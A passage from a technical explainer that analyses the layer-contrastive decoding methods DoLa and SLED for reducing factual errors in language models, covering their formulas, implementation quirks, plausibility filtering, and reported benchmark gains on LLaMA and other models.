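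One difference between Hugging Face's implementation and the textbook JSD is that it averages over the vocabulary instead of summing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this divides every value by 32,000 and lowers the maximum from 0.693 to about 0.00002. The ranking of the candidate layers stays the same, but values from models with different vocabulary sizes are no longer comparable. The original experiments probably averaged too. Chuang and colleagues note that the divergences in the Soyinka map are "scaled by 10⁵". Textbook JSD values would not need this scaling, and averaged values would reach at most about 2.2 after it.

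The code also reverses the two KL terms. It computes each of them with PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div*, a function from the software library on which the implementation runs. The function takes an input, as log-probabilities, and a target. As PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* page defines it, the contribution of each token is the target times the difference between the logarithms of the target and the input, which is the KL divergence from the target to the input. The DoLa code passes the layer's prediction as the input and the average $M$ as the target, so it computes

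$$\tfrac{1}{2}KL(M\,\|\,q_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(M\,\|\,q_j)$$

The textbook formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence has $M$, the average of the two distributions, as the second argument of both KL terms. Some implementations, such as the one in Kornia, a computer-vision library, pass $M$ as the input to the KL function and get the textbook value.

The reversal hardly matters for similar distributions. Without the averaging, the Washington example gives 0.087 instead of 0.077. But the reversed quantity has no upper limit, and it behaves quite differently when the early readout is flat. For example, the early readout may be uniform over 32,000 tokens while the final layer is almost certain of one token. If the final layer gives each of the others a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reversed quantity is 4.49, and if it gives them 10⁻¹², the quantity is 6.21. The textbook JSD is 0.693 in both cases. The reversed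 quantity therefore depends heavily on exactly how improbable the final layer makes tokens that the model would almost never write.

The values *PruneCD* plots look more like the reversed quantity. At layer 16 they range from 4.50 to 24.92 across the tokens of three answers, on a scale the paper doesn't give. If the readouts used to compute them were as flat as the average, the textbook JSD would be near its maximum for every token, and rescaling it could not produce a more than fivefold range.

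It is unclear whether the original experiments also used the reversed order, since the scaling factor is compatible with either. The main pattern in the Soyinka map doesn't depend on the order. The reversed quantity is never smaller than the textbook JSD, so a value near zero means the layers agree closely in both versions.

When a batch contains several texts, Hugging Face's code averages the divergences over all of them before it picks the contrast layer, so every text gets the same layer at each step. The layer then no longer adapts to the individual token, which was the reason for choosing it dynamically.

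## DoLa: subtracting the early prediction from the final one

DoLa favours tokens whose probability has grown between an early layer and the final one. It works on an existing model without further training. It generates each new token in five steps.

1. The model processes the text as usual, and DoLa applies the output head to the hidden state of each layer in the candidate set. For LLaMA-7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers either from 0 to 14 or from 16 to 30, whichever range does better on validation data for the task.
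2. DoLa computes the JSD between the final layer's prediction and each early readout. The layer with the largest JSD becomes the contrast layer, $c$.
3. The plausibility filter removes every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. The fraction is a setting, $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. For each remaining token, DoLa subtracts the logarithm of the early probability from the logarithm of the final one.
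5. A softmax turns the differences back into probabilities, from which the decoder picks the next token. When the model writes its own text, a repetition penalty of 1.2 also lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

Steps 3 and 4 give each token $x$ the score

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_c(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

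The softmax exponentiates these scores, which undoes the logarithm. A token's new probability is therefore its ratio of final to early probability, divided by the sum of the ratios of all surviving tokens. The calculation for the Washington example follows.

| Token | Early readout | Final layer | Ratio | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
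| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Olympia rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and the decoder now gives the right answer. The table treats "Other" as a single token, which passes the filter because its probability of 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.05. If "Other" stood for many rarer tokens, the filter would remove them all and Olympia would reach 0.83.

### What the plausibility filter does

The filter comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the subtraction for pairs of models. The filter is needed because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge. In one of the paper's examples, where the right continuation was the year 1961, the larger model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the smaller one gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Either model would almost never generate that token, but its ratio of about 37,500 was far above that of any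 sensible word.

The opposite problem arises with easy tokens. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and after "unic" both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its ratio is close to 1, so almost any token that had gained a little probability would have a higher ratio. The filter prevents this by removing the alternatives. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only one token survives whenever the final layer gives it a probability above about 0.91, since all the others together then have less than a tenth of its probability.

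This means DoLa can't correct a wrong token if the final layer gives it a probability above 0.91, or choose a right answer with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. In the Washington example, Olympia's probability could rise a thousandfold between the two layers, and DoLa still wouldn't choose it if its final probability were 0.04.

The filter gives less protection when several tokens are plausible and the layers nearly agree. Suppose the final layer gives "in" 0.50 and "during" 0.06, while the early layer gives them 0.52 and 0.05, and no other token passes the filter. The ratios are 0.96 and 1.20, so DoLa ranks "during" higher, although "in" is about eight times as probable in the final layer. DoLa can therefore change the prediction even when the divergence is small. Choosing the layer with the largest JSD makes such cases rarer, but they can still occur when every candidate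 layer nearly agrees with the final one.

### When the late-rising word is false

No step in DoLa involves checking facts. In the version of the Washington example with the city names swapped, Seattle's probability is the one that rises in the late layers, and DoLa raises it to 0.77, even though vanilla decoding (using the final layer's prediction unchanged) gets the answer right.

The evidence on how often false answers rise late is discouraging for DoLa in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 confidently wrong answers from Mistral-7B Instruct with 500 confidently right ones, counting an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The logit lens showed that the top prediction for an answer's first token stopped changing at layer 28.4 of 32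 on average for the wrong answers and 27.3 for the right ones. The false answers therefore also rose to the top in the last few layers, slightly later than the true ones.

The same team tried 24 versions of layer-contrastive decoding, with different layers and strengths of subtraction, on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers per model. Contrasting Mistral-7B's final layer with layer 20 corrected 11% of the errors but made 8% of the correct answers wrong, a net gain of six answers out of 400. Among the versions that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best had a net gain of four.

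This was a hard test, and DoLa's filter would leave most of these answers unchanged because the top token's probability is usually above 0.91. Huang and colleagues also measured how Mistral-7B ranked the first token of the true answer when the model was confidently wrong. The median rank was 6 on questions about better-known subjects and 42 on questions about obscure ones, which is too low for any method that only chooses among the plausible tokens.

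Subtraction also reinforces some errors in models that take images as well as text. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that when models are asked whether an object is present in a picture, contrastive decoding pushes some wrong "Yes" answers further towards "Yes".

### From two models to two layers

Li and colleagues designed the subtraction to make text more fluent and coherent, not more truthful. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model, the "amateur", from those of a large one in the same family, the "expert". In one pairing, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur 125 million. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones, so the subtraction should penalise such text. Human judges preferred the coherence of the resulting text 2.6 times as often as that of text from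 nucleus sampling, a common method that draws from the most probable tokens.

Contrastive decoding requires running two models, and its results depend on the choice of amateur. When Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the amateur for LLaMA-33B, the score on GSM8K fell from 33.8% to 28.4%. They suggest that the smaller model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions also removes some of the larger model's reasoning.

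*The Benefits of Bad Advice* (Gera, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) introduced autocontrastive decoding, which contrasts two layers of a single model instead of two models. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, layer 12 served as the amateur. Unlike DoLa, the method trains a separate output head for the early layer and always contrasts with the same layer. With greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), a diversity score, which is higher when text repeats itself less, rose from 0.21 to 0.75 on Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context, rose from 43% to 55%, above the 51% of a GPT-2 model four times the size.

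Their limitations section adds that, "anecdotally", the method can also increase hallucination, though they give no measurements. DoLa claims the opposite for almost the same operation. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. They argue that a small model hasn't learned enough facts for its layers to differ in factual knowledge, so there is nothing useful to amplify. They checked this by running DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, where the score on the news part of FACTOR fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, and on the Wikipedia part from 31.6% to 20.9%.

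Those scores are worse than the size explanation predicts. Each FACTOR item has four options, so guessing would get 25%. If the layers held no distinct knowledge, the contrast should add noise and move the score towards 25%, but not below it. A shortfall of four points on the nearly 3,000 Wikipedia items is too large to be chance, which suggests that the subtraction systematically favoured false sentences.

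Another possible cause is that GPT-2, like MPT-7B, uses the same weights for its word embedding and its output head. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B but don't mention doing so for GPT-2. The comparison includes only one small model, so we can't separate the effects of size from those of architecture.

### The results on LLaMA in 2023

The main experiments used the four original LLaMA models, which newer models have long since replaced. Each cell gives the vanilla score, then the DoLa score, in percent. The last column compares the time per generated token.

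| Model | Truth\*Info | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 | × 1.06 |
| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 | × 1.08 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 | × 1.07 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 | × 1.01 |

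DoLa's largest gains, 12 to 17 points, are on TruthfulQA's written answers. Gains on FACTOR range from 0.2 to 3.7 points, although Chuang and colleagues describe them as 2 to 4%. They are smallest for the two largest models on Wikipedia. Accuracy on GSM8K rises by 1.3 to 2.8 points, except at 7B, where it falls slightly. DoLa adds little time because the model already computes all its hidden states, so only the additional readouts are new work.

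Some of the gain in Truth\*Info comes from fewer refusals. LLaMA-33B answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions under vanilla decoding and to 8.2% with DoLa. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while its share of informative ones rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Refusals were already rare in the two smaller models.

However, fewer refusals can't be the whole explanation. Refusals count as truthful, so we can subtract them from the truthful answers and calculate how often the model was truthful when it did answer. With DoLa, this share rises from about 39% to 53% for LLaMA-33B and from 28% to 42% for LLaMA-7B, and the other two models also gain about 13 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the model attempts more questions with DoLa, but the gain is consistent across the four sizes.

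The repetition penalty may also have contributed. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. They found that it helped DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K but hurt vanilla decoding, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gains on those two benchmarks. They report no such check for TruthfulQA. The refusal "I have no comment" appears in the instructions before each TruthfulQA question, and common implementations also penalise tokens from the prompt. If theirs did, the penalty would have made refusals less likely even without the contrast between layers.

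GPT-4 also compared chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions and generally preferred those written with DoLa. One example suggests caution about that result. Asked how many atoms are in a grain of salt, LLaMA-33B with DoLa assumed a mass of 0.018 grams and arrived at about 10²⁶ atoms. A grain of that mass has about 4 × 10²⁰. The answer without DoLa was also badly wrong, but GPT-4 gave the DoLa answer 8 points and the other 4, and praised the DoLa answer's accuracy and detail.

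### The multiple-choice gain and how scoring affects it

On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the three scores tell different stories about the same decoder.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 |

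MC2 rises by 13 to 23 points. MC1 improves clearly at 7B but barely changes in the larger models. Out of 817 questions, DoLa answers about five more correctly at 13B, ten fewer at 33B, and two more at 65B.

Part of the rise in MC2 comes from a change in scoring. For this test only, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax because they found the scores were better without it. They report both versions for LLaMA-7B.

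| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Exactly half of the 23.2-point gain in MC2 appears only when the softmax is missing, while MC1 barely changes. The paper doesn't explain why, but the formulas suggest two reasons.

The evaluator scores a reference answer by adding up the log-scores of its tokens, as *TruthFlow* (2025) describes. With the softmax, a token's log-score is $F(x) - \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the ratios over all surviving tokens. Without the softmax, it is $F(x)$. In the Washington example, $Z$ is 5.17, so Olympia's log-score is −0.26 with the softmax and 1.39 without it. $Z$ differs between answers because each answer's earlier tokens are part of the context for its next token.

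The first effect is that omitting the softmax favours longer answers. With the softmax, no token's probability exceeds 1, so each additional token lowers an answer's score or leaves it unchanged. Without it, each token that gained probability between the two layers raises the score. Five tokens whose probability quadrupled multiply the score by 1,024, and ten multiply it by over a million. Favouring longer answers would raise MC2 if the true reference answers tend to be longer than the false ones.

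The second effect concerns the size of the gaps between scores. The earlier example with four reference answers (0.40 and 0.15 for the true ones, 0.25 and 0.20 for the false ones) had an MC2 of 0.55. If we double every log-score, which squares the probabilities before they are normalised again, MC2 rises to 0.64. The answers stay in the same order, so MC1 and MC3 don't change. Wider gaps raise MC2 on questions where a true answer already leads and lower it where a false one does. The average MC2 can therefore change a lot without any answer changing rank.

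The small change in MC1 fits the second effect, but MC3 rose by 3.9 points when the softmax was removed, so some answers must also have changed rank. The vanilla scores are ordinary probabilities, so the headline comparison of 40.6 with 63.8 compares a normalised score with an unnormalised one. The version with the softmax gives a fairer comparison and still shows a gain of 11.6 points.

A third effect, present in both versions, comes from the filter. It normally gives excluded tokens a score of minus infinity, which would make any reference answer containing one impossible, so Chuang and colleagues use −1000 instead. Ordinary scores are a few units per token, so an answer with one excluded token will practically always beat an answer with two, whatever the early layer predicted. Many reference answers probably contain such tokens because the model did not write them. Since the final layer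 alone determines which tokens the filter excludes, part of the ranking may not depend on the contrast. Gera and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the final layer's probabilities for tokens that fail the filter, because some tests compare a fixed set of options.

Chuang and colleagues don't report a run with the filter but without the subtraction, which would measure this third effect. They do report an MC2 of 61.7 at 7B when contrasting with the word embedding alone, which contains no information from the context, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding a layer where a particular fact is still missing.

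The scoring choice also affects comparisons between papers. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists DoLa on LLaMA-7B with an MC2 of 52.21, which matches the version with the softmax. A new method could look much better or worse relative to DoLa on this model depending on whether a paper uses 52.2 or 63.8 as the baseline.

### What a better score can show about the divergence

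DoLa uses the JSD only to choose a layer, then applies the same subtraction whether the largest JSD is 0.02 or 0.6. It does not use a large JSD as a warning or a sign of knowledge, so a better benchmark score is not evidence that a large JSD marks a factual token, much less a true one. Benchmark scores do give some support for choosing the layer by JSD, since DoLa did better on FACTOR than a version that contrasted with a randomly chosen layer.

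The gains are more direct evidence about the ratio of final to early probability. When the written answers improve, plausible tokens whose probability rose in the later layers led to true answers more often than the final layer's first choice did. TruthfulQA suits DoLa because its questions are meant to provoke common falsehoods, and the subtraction penalises popular wrong answers that are already likely in the early layers, like Seattle. The gains are much smaller on FACTOR, whose false sentences are small edits of true ones.

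A contrastive decoder's gains can also come from parts other than the contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested the plausibility filter on its own in models that answer questions about images. When the models sampled their answers at random, the filter alone did about as well as several contrastive methods, because removing unlikely tokens makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. The filter alone can't explain DoLa's gains on TruthfulQA's written answers, StrategyQA or GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding there, which picks the most probable token, and that token always passes the filter. The filter could explain part of GPT-4's preference for DoLa's answers to the chatbot questions, where they sampled.

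In two TruthfulQA examples, DoLa corrected one of LLaMA-33B's answers and worsened the other. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model answered July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it had no comment, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide. Chuang and colleagues don't report the divergence at any token in either example, so readers can't tell whether it was larger on the corrected date than on the invented claim.

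## SLED: using the differences from all layers at once

DoLa contrasts the final layer with a single earlier layer at each step. SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding), a 2024 decoding method from Zhang and colleagues, contrasts the final layer with all the earlier layers and combines the results. It uses the combined result to correct the final layer's prediction, whereas DoLa replaces that prediction with the ratio of the two layers' predictions. Neither method needs further training or an outside source of facts.

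### Treating the layers as steps of training

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which for next-token prediction is the KL divergence from the real-world distribution to the model's own. It usually does this by gradient descent, which computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the layers of a trained model, treating the change from early to final logits as a step of gradient descent because the final logits usually have a lower loss. If the analogy holds, the difference $z_n - z_N$ between the logits at layer $n$ and those at the final layer $N$ points roughly along the gradient at layer $n$.

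Computing that gradient directly requires the correct next token, which is unknown during generation. SLED instead uses the observed difference between the layers. For each possible next token, it computes the gradient that would apply if that token were correct and checks how well this gradient matches the difference. It then moves the final logits a little further towards the tokens that match best.

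For each of six models, Zhang and colleagues tested the analogy on 10,000 combinations of token and early layer from FACTOR, where the correct next token is known. They computed the cosine similarity between the layer difference and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Most of the values were positive, which only means that the angles were below 90 degrees. This is too weak to support their conclusion that the two directions are "very close".

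### The three phases

The first phase scores every token $i$ at every early layer $n$. If token $i$ were correct, the gradient would be $q_n - e_i$, where $q_n$ is the early readout and $e_i$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for token $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the layer difference, with negative values set to zero and the rest squared:

$$m_i^{(n)} = \max\left(\cos(z_n - z_N,\; q_n - e_i),\; 0\right)^2$$

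The second phase adds up each token's scores over all the early layers and divides by the grand total, so that the results sum to 1:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_n m_i^{(n)}}{\sum_n \sum_j m_j^{(n)}}$$

Layers whose difference closely matches a token's gradient produce larger scores and so get more weight. Zhang and colleagues treat the resulting distribution as the model's latent knowledge, an estimate of which token should come next.

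The third phase takes one step of gradient descent from the final logits towards that estimate:

$$\tilde{z}_N(i) = z_N(i) - \beta\,(q_N(i) - m_i)$$

The step size $\beta$ is called the evolution rate. A second setting, the evolution scale $k$, restricts all this to the $k$ most probable tokens at the final layer. SLED gives every other token a very low logit, such as −1000, which practically rules it out. (The formulas assume a softmax temperature of 1.)

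The Washington example shows the arithmetic with one early layer, a rate of 1 and log-probabilities as logits.

| Token | Early readout | Final layer | Early minus final logit | Cosine | Estimate | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.08 |

SLED raises Olympia's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, enough to overtake Seattle. DoLa raised it to 0.77. SLED's change is smaller because it starts from the final layer's logits and moves each by at most the evolution rate.

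### What the scores reward

SLED never computes a JSD or chooses a contrast layer, so its results are evidence about layer differences in general. Good results don't support the idea that a large JSD marks a fact.

The two decoders are still close relatives. Multiplying out the top half of the cosine gives

$$(z_n - z_N)\cdot(q_n - e_i) = KL(q_n\,\|\,q_N) + \ln\frac{q_N(i)}{q_n(i)}$$

The last term is DoLa's score for the token. The KL divergence is the same for every token at a given layer, so it shifts all the scores equally. This shift is why Seattle has a small positive cosine even though its probability fell. The cosine's denominator gives a modest bonus to tokens that already had a high probability at the early layer. Overall, SLED favours the same tokens as DoLa, those whose probability grew by the largest factor.

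SLED therefore has the same limitation. If the two city names are swapped, the arithmetic is identical and SLED raises the probability of Seattle to 0.64. The formula also shows that, in the cosine test, the similarity to the true gradient is positive whenever the token that comes next has gained probability since layer $n$, even if the sentence is false.

Unlike in DoLa, a flat early readout can change the probabilities in SLED, because the estimate then follows the final layer's ranking of the tokens. In the Washington example, a flat readout raises Seattle from 0.50 to 0.58. At any rate up to 2, a flat readout alone can't change which token comes first.

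The rate also limits which errors SLED can correct. At a rate of 1, a token with a final-layer probability above about 0.84 stays ranked first, however strongly the early layers favor another token. At a rate of 2, the limit is about 0.98. DoLa's plausibility filter sets a comparable limit at 0.91.

### Two accounts of why it should work

The paper treats the final layer as the best available guide to the truth, and SLED continues in the direction that leads to it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the paper's co-authors, explain SLED differently in a later post on Google's research blog, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*. They describe it as taking a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers, which allows correct intermediate predictions to override a mistaken final one.

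Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a word problem about buying six toys at 10 tokens each, with 10% off for four or more. After "6 x 10", a typical model writes "=" and gets 60, because "A x B = C" is a common pattern. They report that many intermediate layers predict a second "x" instead, which leads to the correct calculation, 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54.

The two explanations call for opposite corrections. If an intermediate layer gives "x" a higher probability than "=" and the final layer does the reverse, then "=" has gained on "x" between the two layers, and SLED's formula usually favours whatever has gained. The table compares a plain average of two layers with SLED at a rate of 1. The toy-shop probabilities are invented, and in both cases the remaining probability goes to a third entry.

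| Case | Token | Early readout | Final layer | Plain average | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Olympia (right) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| | Seattle (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Toy shop | "x" (right) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | "=" (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Averaging corrects the toy-shop error and leaves the capital wrong. SLED corrects the capital and makes the toy-shop error worse.

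The post may be loosely describing a different quantity, the estimates that SLED derives at early layers. Zhang and colleagues show these estimates for a similar problem, in which a woman earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote "5 x $10 = $50" and left out the overtime rate, but with SLED it continued with "x 1.2". Of the seven early layers shown, the estimates from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 ranked "x" first, and only the one from layer 31 ranked "=" first. These estimates come from subtracting the final logits, so they don't show that the layers themselves predicted "x". They more likely mean that "x" gained more than "=" between those layers and the last.

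The distinction matters when the probability of the right answer peaks in the middle layers and then declines, as it did in *Overthinking the Truth* when prompts contained false examples. SLED would then push the model further from the truth. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, object to the common assumption that the final layer is the most reliable, but their decoder also extrapolates the probabilities of critical tokens beyond that layer.

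### Results on LLaMA-2

Zhang and colleagues compared SLED with vanilla decoding and DoLa on six LLaMA-2 models, using about 5% of the data to choose the settings. Each cell gives the percentage scores for vanilla decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order. The figures come from the paper's second version (November 2024) because a revision in August 2025 dropped the LLaMA models.

| Model | FACTOR Wikipedia | TruthfulQA MC1 | Truth\*Info | GSM8K |
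|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 58.2 / 62.5 / 67.3 | 33.2 / 32.6 / 34.2 | 24.0 / 32.3 / 52.9 | 14.0 / 14.7 / 15.0 |
| 7B Chat | 56.8 / 56.7 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 33.4 / 37.1 | 38.7 / 45.8 / 55.7 | 21.1 / 21.0 / 21.2 |
| 13B Base | 63.7 / 57.1 / 70.9 | 33.7 / 29.3 / 34.2 | 23.3 / 30.1 / 33.3 | 28.7 / 18.9 / 29.3 |
| 13B Chat | 62.1 / 58.1 / 67.5 | 36.5 / 34.5 / 37.1 | 47.1 / 51.2 / 58.9 | 36.5 / 34.6 / 36.5 |
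| 70B Base | 72.8 / 61.9 / 77.5 | 33.7 / 26.9 / 35.1 | 18.5 / 32.1 / 43.7 | 56.3 / 43.4 / 57.1 |
| 70B Chat | 69.1 / 58.3 / 74.0 | 36.0 / 31.6 / 38.3 | 31.3 / 39.9 / 47.7 | 54.6 / 49.1 / 54.8 |

SLED beats vanilla decoding in every comparison, but the gain varies widely. On GSM8K it solves between 1 and 13 more problems out of 1,319, with a gain of only one problem for two of the chat models. On StrategyQA the gain is at most one point. On MC1 it answers between 4 and 19 more questions correctly out of 817. The gains are substantial only on FACTOR (5 to 9 points) and on TruthfulQA's written answers (10 to 29 points).

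SLED improved the written answers for different reasons in different models. LLaMA-2-7B-Base rarely refused to answer. Leaving out refusals, its share of truthful answers was about 27% with vanilla decoding, 34% with DoLa and 56% with SLED. For LLaMA-2-70B-Base the shares were 30%, 53% and 53%, so SLED was no more truthful than DoLa when it attempted an answer. SLED's combined score was higher because its answers were more often informative (83.0%, compared with 70.6% for DoLa).

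### How much of the FACTOR gain comes from the layers

Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that discarding all but the top $k$ tokens produces most of SLED's gain on FACTOR, although they present this rule as a way to save computation. They tried six evolution rates and four evolution scales on a subset of the benchmark. For LLaMA-2-7B-Base, vanilla decoding scored 52% and the best SLED setting, a rate of 2 with ten tokens, scored 68%. With ten tokens and a rate of only 0.01, SLED scored 65.5%.

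A rate of 0.01 can't move any logit by more than 0.01, so the layer differences have almost no influence. The chat version of the same model went from 64% to 72.5% at a rate of 0.01 with 20 tokens, and no setting in the grid did better. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a subset of about 200 items, so differences of two or three points between settings could be noise. The gap between SLED and vanilla decoding at the lowest rate is much larger.

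The most likely explanation is the scoring problem that also affects DoLa's multiple-choice results, in which the sentence with the fewest excluded tokens almost always gets the highest score. A false variant is more likely than the original to contain a token outside the final layer's top $k$.

Two variants of SLED fit this explanation. One used the estimate from the second phase directly as the output, without the final logits. The other skipped the cosines and averaged the rescaled layer differences. On FACTOR with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they scored 63.6% and 62.7%, close to SLED's 65.2% and well above vanilla decoding's 56.8%. On MC1, the first variant scored only 25.2%, against 35.6% for vanilla decoding. If that estimate is the model's latent knowledge, it is less accurate than the ordinary output, at least on this test. Zhang and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that latent knowledge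 is imperfect and should be balanced with the final logits.

The grids for the two 13B models also appear to contain an error. All 24 SLED scores are identical for the base and chat versions, although the vanilla scores differ, so one grid is probably a copy of the other.

The gains on written answers don't have this problem, because discarding the less probable tokens can't change text written with greedy decoding. The rise in Truth\*Info must therefore come from the layer differences, and it is the paper's best evidence that those differences carry useful information.

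### The DoLa baseline

DoLa does surprisingly badly in the table. It scores below vanilla decoding on FACTOR for five of the six models, although Chuang and colleagues found small gains on the same benchmark at all four sizes of the original LLaMA. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues let DoLa choose from all the earlier layers for the multiple-choice tests, not only from the lower or upper half. They defend this setup by arguing that a sound selection rule should not do worse when it has more layers to choose from.

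For the reasoning tasks, the SLED paper also tests DoLa without the repetition penalty of 1.2 that the DoLa paper recommends. DoLa depends on that penalty more than SLED does. When asked whether one can buy a fair trade laptop, LLaMA-2-13B-Base with DoLa got stuck repeating that personal digital assistants are personal digital assistants. On StrategyQA, the same model with DoLa scored 65.6% without a penalty and 67.2% with a penalty of 1.2. With SLED, it scored 66.8% without a penalty and 69.4% with a penalty of 1.02, but only 60.9% at 1.2. SLED still leads when each decoder has its best setting, but DoLa moves from below vanilla decoding (66.1% without a penalty) to above it.

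Less repetition doesn't guarantee better reasoning. When asked whether you can see the moon in Wembley Arena, the model with SLED answered no, on the grounds that London is in the Northern Hemisphere and the moon is in the Southern one.

A smaller experiment on three sets of factual questions (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA) gives a fairer comparison. Both decoders used only layers from the lower part of the model, mostly the even-numbered ones up to 14. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

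| Model and questions | Vanilla | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat, HotpotQA | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 44.4 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| 13B Chat, HotpotQA | 23.8 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| 13B Chat, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| 13B Chat, TriviaQA | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

DoLa never scores below vanilla decoding in these tests, and SLED's lead over DoLa shrinks to 0.1 to 2.4 points. Both methods therefore help a little on ordinary factual questions too.

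### Other model families and the cost in time

DoLa's accuracy drops most on Gemma, Google's family of open models. On FACTOR, DoLa lowers Gemma-2B from 50.9% to 32.9% and Gemma-7B from 60.4% to 36.1%, while SLED raises them to 57.1% and 65.6%. Like GPT-2 and MPT-7B, Gemma uses the same weights for its word embedding and its output head, so when DoLa could choose among all the layers, it may have chosen ones whose predictions mostly repeat the input token. SLED averages over many layers, so a few bad predictions would affect it less.

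DoLa's effect on the same model can also depend on the test. It raised Gemma-2B's MC2 on TruthfulQA from 37.2% to 49.0% but sharply lowered the model's FACTOR score. SLED does not always help either, and it slightly lowered MC3 for the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3-70B and Mixtral-8×7B.

Zhang and colleagues cover Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models in their August 2025 revision, and they no longer claim gains of "up to 20%" over existing methods in the abstract. Rashtchian and Juan report a gain of up to 16% on two challenging datasets in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*.

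Another team reimplemented SLED for newer models with help from its creators. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports LLaMA-2 results consistent with the original ones. But the team chose the evolution rate and scale by a grid search on GSM8K itself, which tends to inflate a method's score on that benchmark. In one of the paper's StrategyQA examples, the question is whether Josh Blue, a comedian with a disability, could take part in the Paralympics. Vanilla decoding and SLED both correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but concluded that he could not.

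Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes only about 4% longer than DoLa to decode. Zhang and colleagues measured 23.6 milliseconds per token for ordinary decoding with LLaMA-2-7B, 29.9 for DoLa and 31.2 for SLED with an evolution scale of 20. SLED was about 32% slower than ordinary decoding at 7B and about 70% slower at 70B. DoLa was nearly as slow as SLED in these tests because it also had to read out every layer, not just its usual candidate set.

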